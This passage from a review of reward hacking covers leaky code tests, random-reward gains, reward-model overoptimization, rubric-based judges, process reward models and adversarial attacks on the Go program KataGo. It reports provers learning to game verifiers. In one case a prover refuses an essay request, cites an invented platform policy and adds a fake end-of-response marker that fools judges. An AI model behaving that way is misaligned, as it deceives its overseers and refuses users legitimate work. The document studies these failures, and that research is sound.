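Wrong programs still earned reward, but when they passed in the same group as right ones, both got the same reward, so training did not favor the wrong ones. In about 12% of the groups with any accepted program, every accepted program was a false positive, and the update favored only those. Even so, the false positives' share of rewarded programs stayed flat.

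The errors shared no obvious trick that the models could learn. On the problem with the most persistent errors, all 55 confirmed wrong programs were different. Zhang also sampled the models before training and found that they already made the same mistakes. For 9 of 11 recurring errors, the characteristic wrong output was at least as common among falsely accepted programs before training as after. Training was therefore exposed to these errors from the start, but each was specific to one problem. This fits Li and colleagues' result with a multiplication network, where one wrong answer that passed everywhere did more damage than scattered ones.

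An audit that took little compute could locate the errors before training. Zhang sampled 16 programs per problem from the untrained model and counted how many passed the original tests but failed the additional ones. This count closely tracked where false positives earned reward during training (rank correlation 0.80), but it didn't predict whether they would harm the model.

The study does not rule out some harm from leaky tests. Both versions improved by less than 3 points on the separate problems, so there was little new skill for leaky tests to reduce. On the 47 separate problems whose own original tests were leaky, the models trained on leaky tests finished 1.6 points behind. However, a few problems accounted for that difference, and it did not clearly appear in the other two models.

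### Better scores from random rewards

A higher score on separate problems is usually good evidence that a prover has learned the task, but it doesn't show that the prover learned it from the verifier. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment by Shao and colleagues in which Qwen2.5-Math-7B received random rewards unrelated to correctness. Its accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 points. Training with correct rewards raised it by 29.1 points, only 7.7 more than random rewards did.

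By the earlier formula, a random reward has a J of 0, so a model trained on it should learn nothing. Llama and OLMo models improved little or got worse, as the formula predicts. The Qwen model's gains also largely disappeared on AIME 2025, a more recent set of competition problems.

Researchers disagree about the cause. Shao and colleagues attribute the gains to clipping, which they argue can reinforce a model's existing habits even when the rewards are random. On their account, training brought out habits such as reasoning in the style of computer code, which helps this model with math.

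Wu and colleagues suspect that Qwen2.5-Math-7B had been trained on the test problems. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, it reconstructed the rest in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. On a new benchmark without this contamination, only correct rewards gave stable gains. Chen and colleagues dispute the clipping explanation because they calculate that the effect of clipping is too small. They also found gains in models outside the Qwen family and think the strength of the starting model matters more.

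In experiments by Lv and colleagues, a Qwen model learned when 40% of the questions had flipped rewards but not at 50%, so its gains did depend on information from the verifier. But of the 46 model-training studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey, 44 use a Qwen model. To tell whether a model gained a skill from training with the verifier or already had it, Gupta and Joshi recommend adding a run with random rewards, testing more than one model family and using benchmarks newer than the model.

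## What happens when the verifier is a judge with no answer key?

Most of the experiments so far had an answer key, a set of tests or an exact program that researchers could use to check the prover's answers. No program can check whether an essay is good or whether medical advice is sound. In robotics, there is usually a correct answer about whether the robot succeeded, but it is hard to establish. Wan, Yue and colleagues (2026) survey about 150 verifiers for robots in *No Free Checker*. They point out that success often has to be inferred from imperfect sensors, that every real trial takes physical time, and that one wrong action can damage the hardware before the task is over. They find that the verifiers that give early, frequent verdicts with few resources are also the ones whose high scores are least informative about the task.

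When a task has no answer key, both the training reward and the oracle reward usually come from a reward model or a prompted judge. The damage researchers measure therefore depends on how reliable the judge behind the oracle reward is.

### Quality rises and then falls

Researchers had often seen a model get worse as its reward rose, but measuring the effect with human ratings was too expensive. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the humans with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters, which picked the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs. They trained smaller reward models on these choices, froze them, and optimized a language model against them. The gold score rose and then fell, while the frozen models' scores kept rising.

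They used two methods of optimization. One was reinforcement learning. The other was best-of-n sampling, in which the language model writes n answers and the reward model picks the one it scores highest. Best-of-n doesn't change the language model, but the chosen answers become less typical of it as n grows. The KL divergence between the chosen answers and ordinary ones is

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

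where log is the natural logarithm. If d is the square root of the KL divergence and R is the gain in gold score, the results fit these two formulas:

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

The constant α sets how fast quality improves at first, and β sets how quickly further optimization erodes the gain. Suppose, to take made-up values, that α is 1 and β is 0.25. Best-of-n then gives these results:

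| Answers per question (n) | KL divergence | d | Gain in gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.40 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 147 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

The gain peaks at d = α/(2β), which is 2 here, and its maximum value is α²/(4β), which is 1. A reward model with half the β would double the maximum gain, but reaching it would take about 24 million answers per question.

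Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, then tested its predictions up to n = 60,000. Larger reward models had a smaller β. A larger language model gained less from optimization, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence as a smaller model's. A KL penalty during reinforcement learning had the same effect as stopping earlier, although the researchers warn that this may depend on their settings.

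Gao and colleagues also explain why true quality falls instead of leveling off. If a reward model's score were true quality plus independent, normally distributed noise, picking high-scoring answers would partly mean picking answers whose noise happened to be high. True quality would then rise more slowly than the score, but it would never fall. They therefore attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike those the reward model saw in training. For example, longer answers may have been better throughout the training data, but a prover can write answers far longer than any in that data.

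The gold model was a reward model with a similar design to the models it was used to check, so it may have shared some of their errors. Its score also doesn't measure any difference between the labels and what people want.

### What later work changed

The same pattern appears in methods that train a language model directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's preferences as the gold score and found that the reinforcement learning formula fitted well, though a simple quadratic in d fitted about as well.

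Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how the amount of preference data affects the peak. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive one. If the reward model learns from M comparisons and the optimized model may move a KL divergence of at most K from its starting point, the largest possible gain is roughly proportional to

√(the smaller of log M and K)

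More optimization helps only until K reaches about log M, where M is the number of comparisons. Beyond that, it risks exploiting the reward model's errors. Extra data helps slowly, since going from 10,000 comparisons to 100 million doubles log M but raises the largest possible gain by only 41%.

They tested the rule with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For their smallest reward model, the square root of log M explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak, log M explained 99.0%, and M itself explained 57.1%. The experiment is therefore better evidence for slow growth than for the exact formula. The researchers selected among existing answers and did not train a prover.

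Size alone has not made reward models robust. *HARVE* (2026) tested eight open reward models on pairs of answers, one good and one designed to exploit them. The models preferred the good answer in 67.5% to 84.1% of pairs on average, and every model had at least one weak category. The largest, with 20 billion parameters, did worse than several smaller ones in most categories.

### A weak judge and a strong judge

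A judge of open-ended answers often works from a rubric, which is a list of weighted criteria. One criterion might be that a medical answer lists at least three symptoms. The reward is the share of the total weight that the answer earns. This reward can be wrong because the judge misapplies the rubric or because the rubric leaves something out. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measure the two problems separately. Unlike the CHERRL researchers, they did not plant a bias in the judge.

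In one study, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was trained with GRPO on medical and science questions, with either GPT-4o-mini or the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B as the training judge. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 then scored the same answers with the same rubrics, so any difference between the panel's scores and the training judge's came from the judges.

Every 25 training steps, the researchers identified the criteria that the training judge credited now but had not credited at the previous checkpoint. They calculated the share of these new credits, by weight, that all three panel members rejected. They counted only new credits to measure what the prover was currently learning, excluding what it could already do.

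| Training judge | Subject | Agreement with panel before training | New credits that the whole panel rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Medicine | 82.9% | Rose from 39% to 65% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Science | 75.8% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Medicine | 92.1% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Science | 92.1% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

With the weak judge, the training reward kept rising after the panel's score leveled off. Provers with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed the same increase in wrongly given credit on the medical questions.

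Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 53,447 cases of wrongly given credit into three groups of similar size. In the first, the judge gave full credit to an answer that met only part of a criterion. In the second, it credited something the answer implied but never stated. In the third, it accepted a related idea or a mention of the general topic in place of the specific claim. The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but in nearly the same proportions. The prover was therefore gaining credit from more of the judge's ordinary mistakes, rather than from one special trick like the lone brace.

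The prover trained with the weak judge also learned something useful, as it improved on HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark with rubrics written by physicians. Its score rose from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then slipped to 0.277 by step 450. The prover trained with the strong judge reached 0.319 and ended at 0.316.

The panel's members agreed imperfectly with human experts, scoring between 79.4 and 81.3 on a 100-point measure of agreement. The strong judge, GPT-OSS-120B, scored about 80, so it may have been right to credit some of the answers from its runs that the panel rejected. GPT-4o-mini scored about 75. Each combination of judge and subject also had only one training run.

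### Finding the turning point without a panel

Running three frontier judges at every checkpoint is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a measure that needs no judge. They show the prover the rubric and have it write ten answers to each question. They then calculate how probable the prover finds those answers with the rubric in view and without it. The self-internalization gap is

gap = average log-probability per token without the rubric − the same average with the rubric

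The gap is normally negative, because the answers are more probable when the prover is given the rubric it followed in writing them. If the typical probability per token is 0.50 with the rubric and 0.40 without it, the gap is log 0.40 − log 0.50, or −0.22. If training raises the probability without the rubric to 0.45, the gap shrinks to −0.11. A gap near zero means that the prover writes in much the same way with or without the rubric.

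The comparison is useful because the untrained model already wrote good answers when it had the rubric. The panel scored these answers 0.75 on medical questions, compared with 0.25 for answers written without the rubric. The gap followed the panel's score closely in all four runs, with correlations between 0.91 and 0.97. Under the weak judge, the gap stopped closing in the middle of training, within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score. The training reward did not show that the panel's score had peaked.

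The gap can show that a prover has stopped learning to satisfy the rubric, but not that the rubric is bad. The gap kept closing until the end of training under the strong judge, even though other evidence suggested that the answers had become worse.

### When the rubric is the problem

That evidence came from asking the three panel models to compare answers from before and after training. With the rubric, they preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of the medical questions. When they rated the answers without it, they preferred the original model's answers on 78.4%. This run used the strong training judge, so applying the rubric better had not solved the problem.

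| Quality, on a scale of 1 to 7 | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The rubrics put 90.2% of their weight on things an answer should contain and 8.6% on errors or content it should avoid. A rubric writer can easily list facts that belong in an answer, but not every way an answer could be wrong or bloated. During training, the prover went from meeting 27.6% of the criteria for what to include to meeting 42.5%, but it met slightly fewer of the criteria for what to avoid. Its answers became almost three times as long and contained more incorrect claims.

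Mahmoud and colleagues call this evidence correlational because they didn't train a prover on rubrics with a different balance. The judges without a rubric weren't neutral, since their instructions were to penalize padding and to rate a long answer with several errors below a shorter, accurate one. No human experts compared the two sets of answers, so the 78.4% reflects a disagreement between two ways of judging and doesn't directly measure harm.

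The HealthBench result is harder to interpret because HealthBench also uses rubrics, which put 76.1% of their weight on things to include. The prover trained against the strong judge improved on that benchmark, but the judges without rubrics rated its answers there slightly lower overall than the original model's (4.41 versus 4.64). An outside benchmark can therefore share a training rubric's bias.

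### Judges that reason before scoring

If weak judges are the problem, letting the judge reason before it gives a score might help. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, using a setup like Gao's. Their gold judge was GPT-OSS-120B, which Mahmoud and colleagues used as their strong training judge. They trained smaller judges to reproduce its scores, which ranged from 0 to 9. Some of these judges gave a score immediately, while others first wrote out their reasoning, which they had learned to do by imitating the gold judge's reasoning.

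The table shows how well several of these judges agreed with the gold judge (100 is perfect agreement) before any prover trained against them. The last column shows how the gold judge rated the provers trained against them.

| Training judge | Agreement with gold judge | Gold judge's rating of the provers |
|---|---|---|
| No reasoning, 14B | 87.8 | Fell after an early peak |
| No reasoning, with rubrics, 14B | 89.7 | Fell after an early peak |
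| Reasoning without imitation, 8B | 86.0 | Stayed low |
| Reasoning learned by imitation, 4B | 85.9 | Became very high |
| Reasoning learned by imitation, 8B | 89.3 | Became very high |

Provers exploited the non-reasoning judges at every size from 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. Larger judges only delayed the exploitation, and a KL penalty didn't prevent it. Agreement with the gold judge, measured in advance, was again a poor predictor of exploitation, since the 4B reasoning judge had lower agreement than the 14B judge that provers exploited.

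The researchers read the answers of a prover based on Llama-3.1-8B and found that it had learned to fool both the reasoning judge and the gold judge, so the gold judge's scores were not good evidence that reasoning judges had solved the problem. When asked for an essay on habits that lead to success, the prover refused and claimed that a platform policy forbade such writing. It then added a false end-of-response marker, praised its refusal, and made up a policy banning exactly what the user had requested. It used this strategy consistently in the 100 examples they inspected. The researchers rewrote the gold judge's instructions several times to catch this trick, but it still failed to do so.

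The trick also worked on a judge that wasn't used in training. On the creative writing section of Arena-Hard-V2, a public benchmark, GPT-4.1 preferred this prover's answers to a baseline model's 89.6% of the time. That placed the prover between Gemini 2.5 (85.2%) and OpenAI's o3 (92.4%). On the benchmark's harder general prompts, it scored 39.1%. A second prover, trained with a judge that compared pairs of answers, scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on the harder prompts. It added its own requirements to the question, and GPT-4.1 tended to treat them as the user's.

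Imitation may explain why the gold judge failed. Only the judges that had learned from the gold judge's reasoning produced provers it rated highly, so those judges may have copied its weaknesses along with its standards. Imitation can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-4.1 supplied none of the reasoning. Provers based on two Qwen models did less well on Arena-Hard, so the result also depends on the starting model.

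The gold judge's scores rose sharply only after about 700 to 1,000 training steps, and Mahmoud's runs lasted fewer than 500. Steps in the two studies aren't directly comparable, but the lack of a trend under GPT-OSS-120B in Mahmoud's runs doesn't show that it would withstand longer training.

### Rephrasing the answers

Another way to look for exploitation is to reword an answer without changing its meaning. If the reward drops, part of it came from style. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) applied this test to process reward models, which score each step of a solution instead of only the final answer. They used competition math problems, so they could compare the result with an answer key that the prover never trained on.

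They trained a small Qwen model against a process reward model called Skywork. On new problems, its average reward rose from 0.246 to 0.641. After another model had rephrased the solutions, the reward was 0.472. The share of the gain that disappeared was

(0.641 − 0.472) / (0.641 − 0.246) = 43%

Rephrasing ordinary solutions changed their scores by only −0.02 on average, which suggests that rephrasing alone does not lower scores much. This control used a larger version of Skywork, so the comparison is not exact.

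The other 57% of the gain remained after rephrasing, but most of it can't have been real improvement either, because accuracy on the training problems never rose above 4%. The test can reveal exploits that depend on style, but rephrasing a flawed argument doesn't fix it, so a reward that remains may still be undeserved. Without an answer key, a developer could easily have mistaken the remaining gain for better reasoning.

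A second process reward model, made by the Qwen team, looks for the first wrong step. Within 100 training steps, the prover had learned to write just one sentence announcing that it would solve the problem step by step. The sentence contained no error, so it earned a perfect reward, while accuracy fell to zero. Tiwari and colleagues had earlier searched for strings of tokens that would raise the scores this reward model gave to flawed solutions, and found none. The search added text to existing solutions, so it could not find an exploit that omits the solution.

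### Rescoring with judges the prover never saw

Gao's gold model, Mahmoud's panel and GPT-4.1 all served as oracles, since no prover trained against them. If the training judge's score rises while the oracle's falls, the prover has probably learned something specific to the training judge. This pattern appeared with the weak medical judge and with every non-reasoning judge in Liu's experiments.

A rise in both scores is weaker evidence of improvement, because the judges may share a flaw. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, one trick fooled the training judge, the gold judge and GPT-4.1. In Mahmoud's experiment, the panel used the same rubric as the training judge, so its scores couldn't reveal what the rubric left out. Removing the rubric exposed a problem that more judges using it would have missed.

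Using several unseen judges helps less than their number suggests. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which nine frontier judges were worth only about two independent votes, because they tended to make the same mistakes. By a standard formula, n judges whose errors have a correlation of r are worth

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent judges. Nine judges are worth two if r is about 0.44, and at that correlation a panel of three is worth about 1.6. Choosing judges from different companies may lower the correlation, but Mahmoud's panel included a model from OpenAI, which also made both training judges.

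Judges can also become less reliable as provers improve, even if no prover is trained against them. In another study that Gupta and Joshi cite, a judge without reference answers rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weaker model but only 17% of those from a stronger one.

Some checks don't depend on a judge's opinion. Liu and colleagues found the false refusals by reading the answers, but counting refusals would have revealed the problem much earlier. Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, describes a program that rewrote a judge's instructions to bring its ratings of code closer to reference ratings. One rewrite deleted the scoring rubric. The judge then returned no ratings, so the software filled in a 3 out of 5 for everything. This reduced the average error from 0.96 to 0.92, so the program kept the change. Wahi argues that mechanical checks should be able to overrule a judge's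 approval, and a check for missing ratings would have caught this failure. Such checks can rule out particular failures, but they can't establish whether an essay is good.

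## What do Go programs show about training against a fixed opponent?

The rules of the board game Go determine who wins, so researchers can measure success against a fixed opponent without relying on a judge. As in the test of the liar's poker program Solly, they train a new player, called an adversary, only to beat a frozen opponent that stands in for the verifier. The adversary can win either by playing Go well or by exploiting mistakes that this particular opponent makes.

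In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained adversaries against KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program at the time. KataGo had learned by playing against itself, which is called self-play. This gave some reason to expect it to be hard to exploit, because self-play rewards each side for punishing the other's mistakes, and idealized versions of it end in a strategy that no opponent can exploit.

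### Captures and the end of a game

Black and White take turns placing a stone on an empty point of a 19 × 19 grid. Stones of the same color connected along the grid lines form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. A lone stone in the middle of the board has four liberties. When the opponent fills a group's last liberty, the whole group comes off the board.

A player may pass instead of placing a stone, and the game ends when both players pass in a row. Each player then scores one point for every stone they have on the board and every empty intersection that only their stones surround. White gets 6.5 extra points for moving second.

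Human players usually agree on which stones are doomed and remove them before counting. The computer rules in these experiments involve no such agreement. A program removes stones only from provably safe areas, so a stray enemy stone anywhere else can stop a large area from counting.

### Training against a frozen KataGo

KataGo's neural network takes a position and produces a probability for each possible move and an estimate of who will win. The program can play straight from the network or search ahead first. Researchers measure search in visits, roughly the number of positions the program examines before each move. Wang and colleagues estimate that their KataGo network played like a weak professional without search and better than any human when it used more than 128 visits.

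The adversary played all its training games against a frozen KataGo. It learned only from its own moves, because learning from KataGo's moves would have taught it to imitate KataGo. When the adversary searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies, so it could plan for replies that KataGo would make but a good player would avoid. The attacker must be able to run the opponent's network on any position, but doesn't need access to its weights.

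The adversary began with random weights and would have lost almost every game to a strong opponent. The researchers therefore trained it first against an early version of KataGo and switched to a later version each time the adversary's win rate passed a threshold. In their second attack, they also increased KataGo's search in steps, up to 131,072 visits. Each opponent stayed fixed while the adversary trained against it.

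The random start also steered training toward finding weaknesses instead of producing a stronger Go player. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) reports that an adversary that started as a copy of KataGo made no progress against KataGo in 50 million training steps. This may be because a strong player rarely tries the odd moves that an exploit needs, which would fit the exposure account.

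### Winning by getting KataGo to pass

The first adversary won 1,047 of 1,048 games (99.9%) against KataGo when KataGo played without search. Training the adversary took 20.4 GPU-days (days of work by one V100 graphics processor), or 0.13% of the GPU time that Wang and colleagues estimate it took to train KataGo.

The adversary secured one corner and scattered stones over the rest of the board, where KataGo seemed to be far ahead. KataGo passed, then the adversary passed, which ended the game. The adversary scored its corner, while its scattered stones stopped KataGo from scoring the territory around them. In a sample of 250 games, KataGo's network predicted a win by about 135 points on average just before KataGo passed and lost by about 86 points.

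A human might also have passed, because under human rules the scattered stones would have come off the board. Some people therefore suggested that KataGo was only following human conventions. Wang and colleagues reply that they had switched off KataGo's features for human-style play, and that it had trained on these computer rules more often than on any other set.

The researchers then patched KataGo by hand so that it could not pass while it had a legal move outside its own safe territory. The adversary lost all 1,000 games against the patched program, which was about as strong as the original in ordinary play. The adversary also could not exploit the unpatched program once that program searched with 32 visits.

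However, the patch created a new weakness. In a position called a seki, whichever player moves first in a contested area loses stones there, so both should pass if nothing else is left to play. The patched KataGo had to move instead, and another adversary learned to set up such positions consistently.

### Capturing a ring of stones

Wang and colleagues repeated their attack on the patched program and got an adversary with a different method. This cyclic adversary took 2,223 GPU-days to train, or 14% of their estimate for KataGo. (Tseng and colleagues later raised the estimate for KataGo, which lowers the share to 10%.)

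| KataGo's visits per move | Patched? | Games | Cyclic adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| No search | Yes | 1,048 | 100% |
| 4,096 | Yes | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| 4,096 | No | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | No | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | No | 50 | 72% |

The last figure comes from 50 games, so it is uncertain by about 12 percentage points either way. Ten million visits is far more than anyone uses in normal play, since a single move at that setting takes over an hour on high-end consumer hardware.

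The adversary first places a small group that looks doomed. KataGo surrounds it, and the surrounding stones form a ring. The adversary then builds a wall around the ring and gradually removes its liberties. In one game the researchers analyzed, KataGo could have saved the ring at any time before move 189, with moves that a player with a few months' experience might find. It played elsewhere, and the adversary captured the whole ring. In a typical game, the network estimates KataGo's chance of winning at above 99% until shortly before the capture, often until one move before.

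David Wu, who created KataGo, suspects that as information spreads around the ring, the network can't detect when that information has returned to its starting point, so it counts the same liberties several times. The researchers found that breaking a ring by changing the color of one stone could drastically change the network's evaluation, even when the change barely affected the real state of the game. This shows that the network evaluates rings in particular incorrectly, but it doesn't prove Wu's explanation.

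The cyclic adversary first learned a different exploit. After about 220 million training steps, it was beating KataGo without search mainly by capturing large groups that were short of liberties but did not form rings. It began to rely on capturing rings at around 270 million steps, but it struggled against KataGo with search until nearly 500 million. Later exploits also followed the first in the experiments with language model judges.

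More search helped KataGo but did not remove the flaw. Wang and colleagues took ten positions in which KataGo, searching with 1,600 visits, had missed its last chance to win. With 500,000 visits, it found a winning move in eight of them. The adversary partly made up for this by setting traps that took more moves to play out. The capture came an average of 6.4 moves after KataGo's last chance to win when KataGo used 1,600 visits, and 8.4 moves after when it used ten million. In five positions from games against KataGo with a million visits, KataGo did not find the right move even with a billion.

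### How to tell an exploit from strong play

To test whether the adversary beats KataGo in 97% of games because it is better at Go, Wang and colleagues looked for non-transitivity, in which A beats B and B beats C, yet C beats A. Such a loop would be impossible if a single level of skill decided every game. Here, the adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats human players, and human amateurs beat the adversary.

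One of the researchers, a novice at Go, beat the cyclic adversary by 36.5 and 65.5 points. On KGS, a public Go server, the adversary played more than 2,300 games and ranked around 17 kyu, a novice's level. When it played against people, its search still predicted KataGo's replies rather than the human's, which may have weakened it. Wang and colleagues doubt that better predictions would have helped much, because the adversary's attacks often failed even against other versions of KataGo.

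A loop of wins doesn't by itself show which player is exploiting which. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, each choice beats one other and none is stronger overall. In Go, results against a wide range of opponents show that the adversary is exploiting KataGo, because KataGo beats top professionals while the adversary loses to beginners. As with unseen judges, though, a new opponent may have the same flaw as the old one.

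Other Go programs share the weakness that the cyclic adversary exploits in KataGo. Without further training, the adversary won 8 of 132 games (6.1%) against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 (3.5%) against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. These rates are low, but the adversary's search was still predicting KataGo's replies rather than those of its actual opponent, and even the best human players almost never beat these programs.

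People got better results by learning the idea behind the attack. Kellin Pelrine, an expert player on the research team, studied the adversary's games and then played without a computer's help. He won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo bot that was the strongest then available on KGS. He also beat KataGo and Leela Zero when each used 100,000 visits. Others have since used ring attacks to beat ELF OpenGo, FineArt and Sai.

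Pelrine beat the KGS bot after giving it nine free stones at the start. By contrast, when Shin Jinseo, the world's strongest professional, played an official match against KataGo in 2026, he received two free stones and extra time. Go Magic's *Shin Jinseo vs KataGo* (2026) explains that humans can no longer compete with top programs on even terms. Pelrine and Shin played different versions of KataGo, but the contrast shows that exploiting a specific weakness can help a player much more than general skill.

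### Adding the attack to KataGo's training

From December 2022, Wu started about 0.08% of KataGo's self-play games from ring positions, which he had selected from the adversary's games and varied by hand. By May 2023, the original cyclic adversary won 5.9% of its games against the new network when the network played without search, and none of 400 when it played with search.

Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary for another 1,155 GPU-days against the retrained networks. Its win rate recovered to 47% at 4,096 visits and 17.5% at 100,000, and it still won by capturing rings. In the published example, the ring had moved from a corner to the middle of one side. The adversary's win rate against the older KataGo fell from 97% to 56%, so it had also become more specialized.

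Tseng and colleagues tested later versions of this defense. They also tested two others, which were repeating rounds of attack and defense and replacing KataGo's type of neural network. The table shows what it took to beat each defended program. The last column is the adversary's training compute, including that of any earlier adversary it started from, divided by the training compute of the program it attacked.

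| Defense | Adversary | Program's visits | Adversary's wins | Relative training cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen positions, to December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| Chosen positions, to December 2023 | Retrained cyclic | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| Chosen positions, to May 2024 | Larger ring | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| Chosen positions, to May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| Nine rounds | Last adversary of the series | 4,096 | 59% | 26% |
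| Nine rounds | Last adversary of the series | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| Nine rounds | Newcomer | 512 | 81% | 5% |
| Nine rounds | Newcomer | 4,096 | 4% | 5% |
| Different network | Retrained cyclic | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

The gift adversary, which doesn't use a ring, sets up a position in which KataGo needlessly plays a stone that lets the adversary capture two stones. KataGo then needs to capture one stone back, but a rule against repeating an earlier board position forbids the move. As a result, a group of the adversary's stones that had looked dead survives. Against deep search, this attack was much weaker than the ring attacks.

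In February 2024, Wu added positions from the gift adversary and the retrained cyclic adversary to KataGo's training. By May, the gift adversary's win rate at 512 visits had fallen from 91% to 0%, and the cyclic adversary's at 4,096 visits had fallen from 65% to 3%. Tseng and colleagues then gave the adversary that Wang's team had retrained in 2023 another 293 GPU-days of training, about 0.7% of the compute used to train the new KataGo network. This produced the adversary with the larger ring, which won 75% of its games. Pelrine found this attack comparatively easy to copy and used it to beat the December network at 4,096 visits on his third attempt.

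### Nine rounds of attack and defense

Chosen positions cover only attacks that someone has already found. Tseng and colleagues therefore alternated between training KataGo and training the adversary, starting from the 2022 KataGo network and the original cyclic adversary. In each round, KataGo trained until its results against the latest adversary stopped improving, and the adversary then trained against the new, frozen KataGo. About 18% of KataGo's training games were against the adversary, and the rest were self-play to preserve its general skill.

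KataGo quickly learned to win more than 95% of games against each adversary when it used 256 visits. After the ninth round, it could beat all the adversaries it had trained against. But the next adversary, trained against the final network, won 59% of games at 4,096 visits. A developer who tested KataGo only against the earlier adversaries would have wrongly concluded that the repair was almost complete.

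Every adversary in the series used a ring, although the rings differed in size, position and the shape of the group inside. A human who can stop one version of the attack can almost certainly stop them all, but KataGo's defenses did not carry over between versions in the same way.

The nine rounds of defense took 282 GPU-days, and training the nine adversaries took 5,114, about 18 times as much. Teaching KataGo to resist a known attack therefore took relatively little compute, and the compute needed to find new attacks limited the number of rounds. An attacker still has the advantage, because a defense fails if even one attack works.

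The training did make some attacks harder. The newcomer in the table, which never played against the intermediate versions of KataGo, won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. A second newcomer won 91% at 512 visits and 5% at 4,096. Against the undefended program, the original adversary had won 97% at 4,096 visits. Yet the last adversary of the series won 42% at 65,536 visits, so some attacks still worked against deep search. It is hard to predict whether more training would have helped the newcomers, because the original adversary made little progress for hundreds of GPU-days before it suddenly began to beat KataGo with search.

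The defense also weakened ordinary play. At 4,096 visits, the 2022 network won 66% of its games against the version that had gone through nine rounds, although both were still far stronger than any human.

### Replacing the network

KataGo and the other programs known to be vulnerable probably all used convolutional networks, in which each layer mostly combines information from neighboring points. Wu suggested that such a network might learn a local rule for judging whether a group is safe, and that the rule might fail for large groups. A transformer, the type of network behind large language models, can directly combine information from distant parts of the board.

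To test whether this would help, Tseng and colleagues trained a transformer by self-play from scratch. At 65,536 visits, it won two of three games against professionals. The original cyclic adversary, which had never trained against a transformer, won 2.5% of its games when the transformer used 512 visits. After further training, the adversary won 78% of its games even when the transformer used 65,536 visits.

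The adversary's relative compute of 467% is misleading, because the transformer took only 563 GPU-days to train and the adversary's total includes its earlier training against KataGo. The adversary's additional training took 409 GPU-days, or 73% of the transformer's total.

The transformer also misjudged a ring on an 11 × 11 board, so the full board's size can't be the only cause. Tseng and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks are not the cause, although they allow that a much deeper transformer might do better. They suspect that the cause is self-play. A program that only plays opponents with its own strengths and way of judging positions may never encounter the games that would expose its mistake.

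Mixing the two designs may help somewhat. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* presents ResTNet, which combines convolutional and transformer layers, partly to handle circular groups. According to Tseng and colleagues, an earlier report on ResTNet found it more robust than a similarly sized convolutional network on a set of ring positions, but still vulnerable.

### KataGo since 2024

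Tseng and colleagues did not attack the larger convolutional networks that KataGo began releasing in May 2024, because doing so would have required changes to their own software. KataGo's *Extra Networks* page mentions training through 2025 to fix blind spots and misjudged positions, and notes that neural networks for Go are still relatively weak at handling very large groups and races to capture.

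In 2026, KataGo also released networks based on transformers. AI Sensei, a Go analysis service that uses them, says in its announcement *transformers are here better analysis for everyone* that these networks make fewer mistakes in complicated fights. That claim is about ordinary games, in which the opponent hasn't been trained to beat the program. The attacks by Wang, Tseng and their colleagues don't show whether a new adversary could beat the transformers or the larger convolutional networks.

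## What do poker and other multi-agent games show?

The attacks on KataGo show that it has flaws, but not how much a perfect attacker could win, because Go has far too many positions for anyone to calculate a best response. In some versions of poker, researchers can calculate the best response exactly, or prove that it would win at least a certain amount. They can therefore compare a program's results against ordinary opponents with its results against the opponent that would beat it by the most.

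### Exact exploitability in limit poker

In two-player Texas hold'em, each player has two private cards, and both share five public cards that appear in stages between four rounds of betting. Before each hand, one player pays a forced bet called the big blind and the other pays half as much. A player can then fold (give up the hand), call (match the opponent's bet) or raise. The rules fix the size of each raise in limit poker, while in no-limit poker a player can raise by any amount up to all their chips.

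Researchers measure results in thousandths of a big blind per hand (mb/h). A player who always folds loses 1,000 mb/h when paying the big blind and 500 when paying the small blind, so the average loss is 750. A program that loses more than that would do better to fold every hand. Strong human professionals aim to win at least 50 mb/h.

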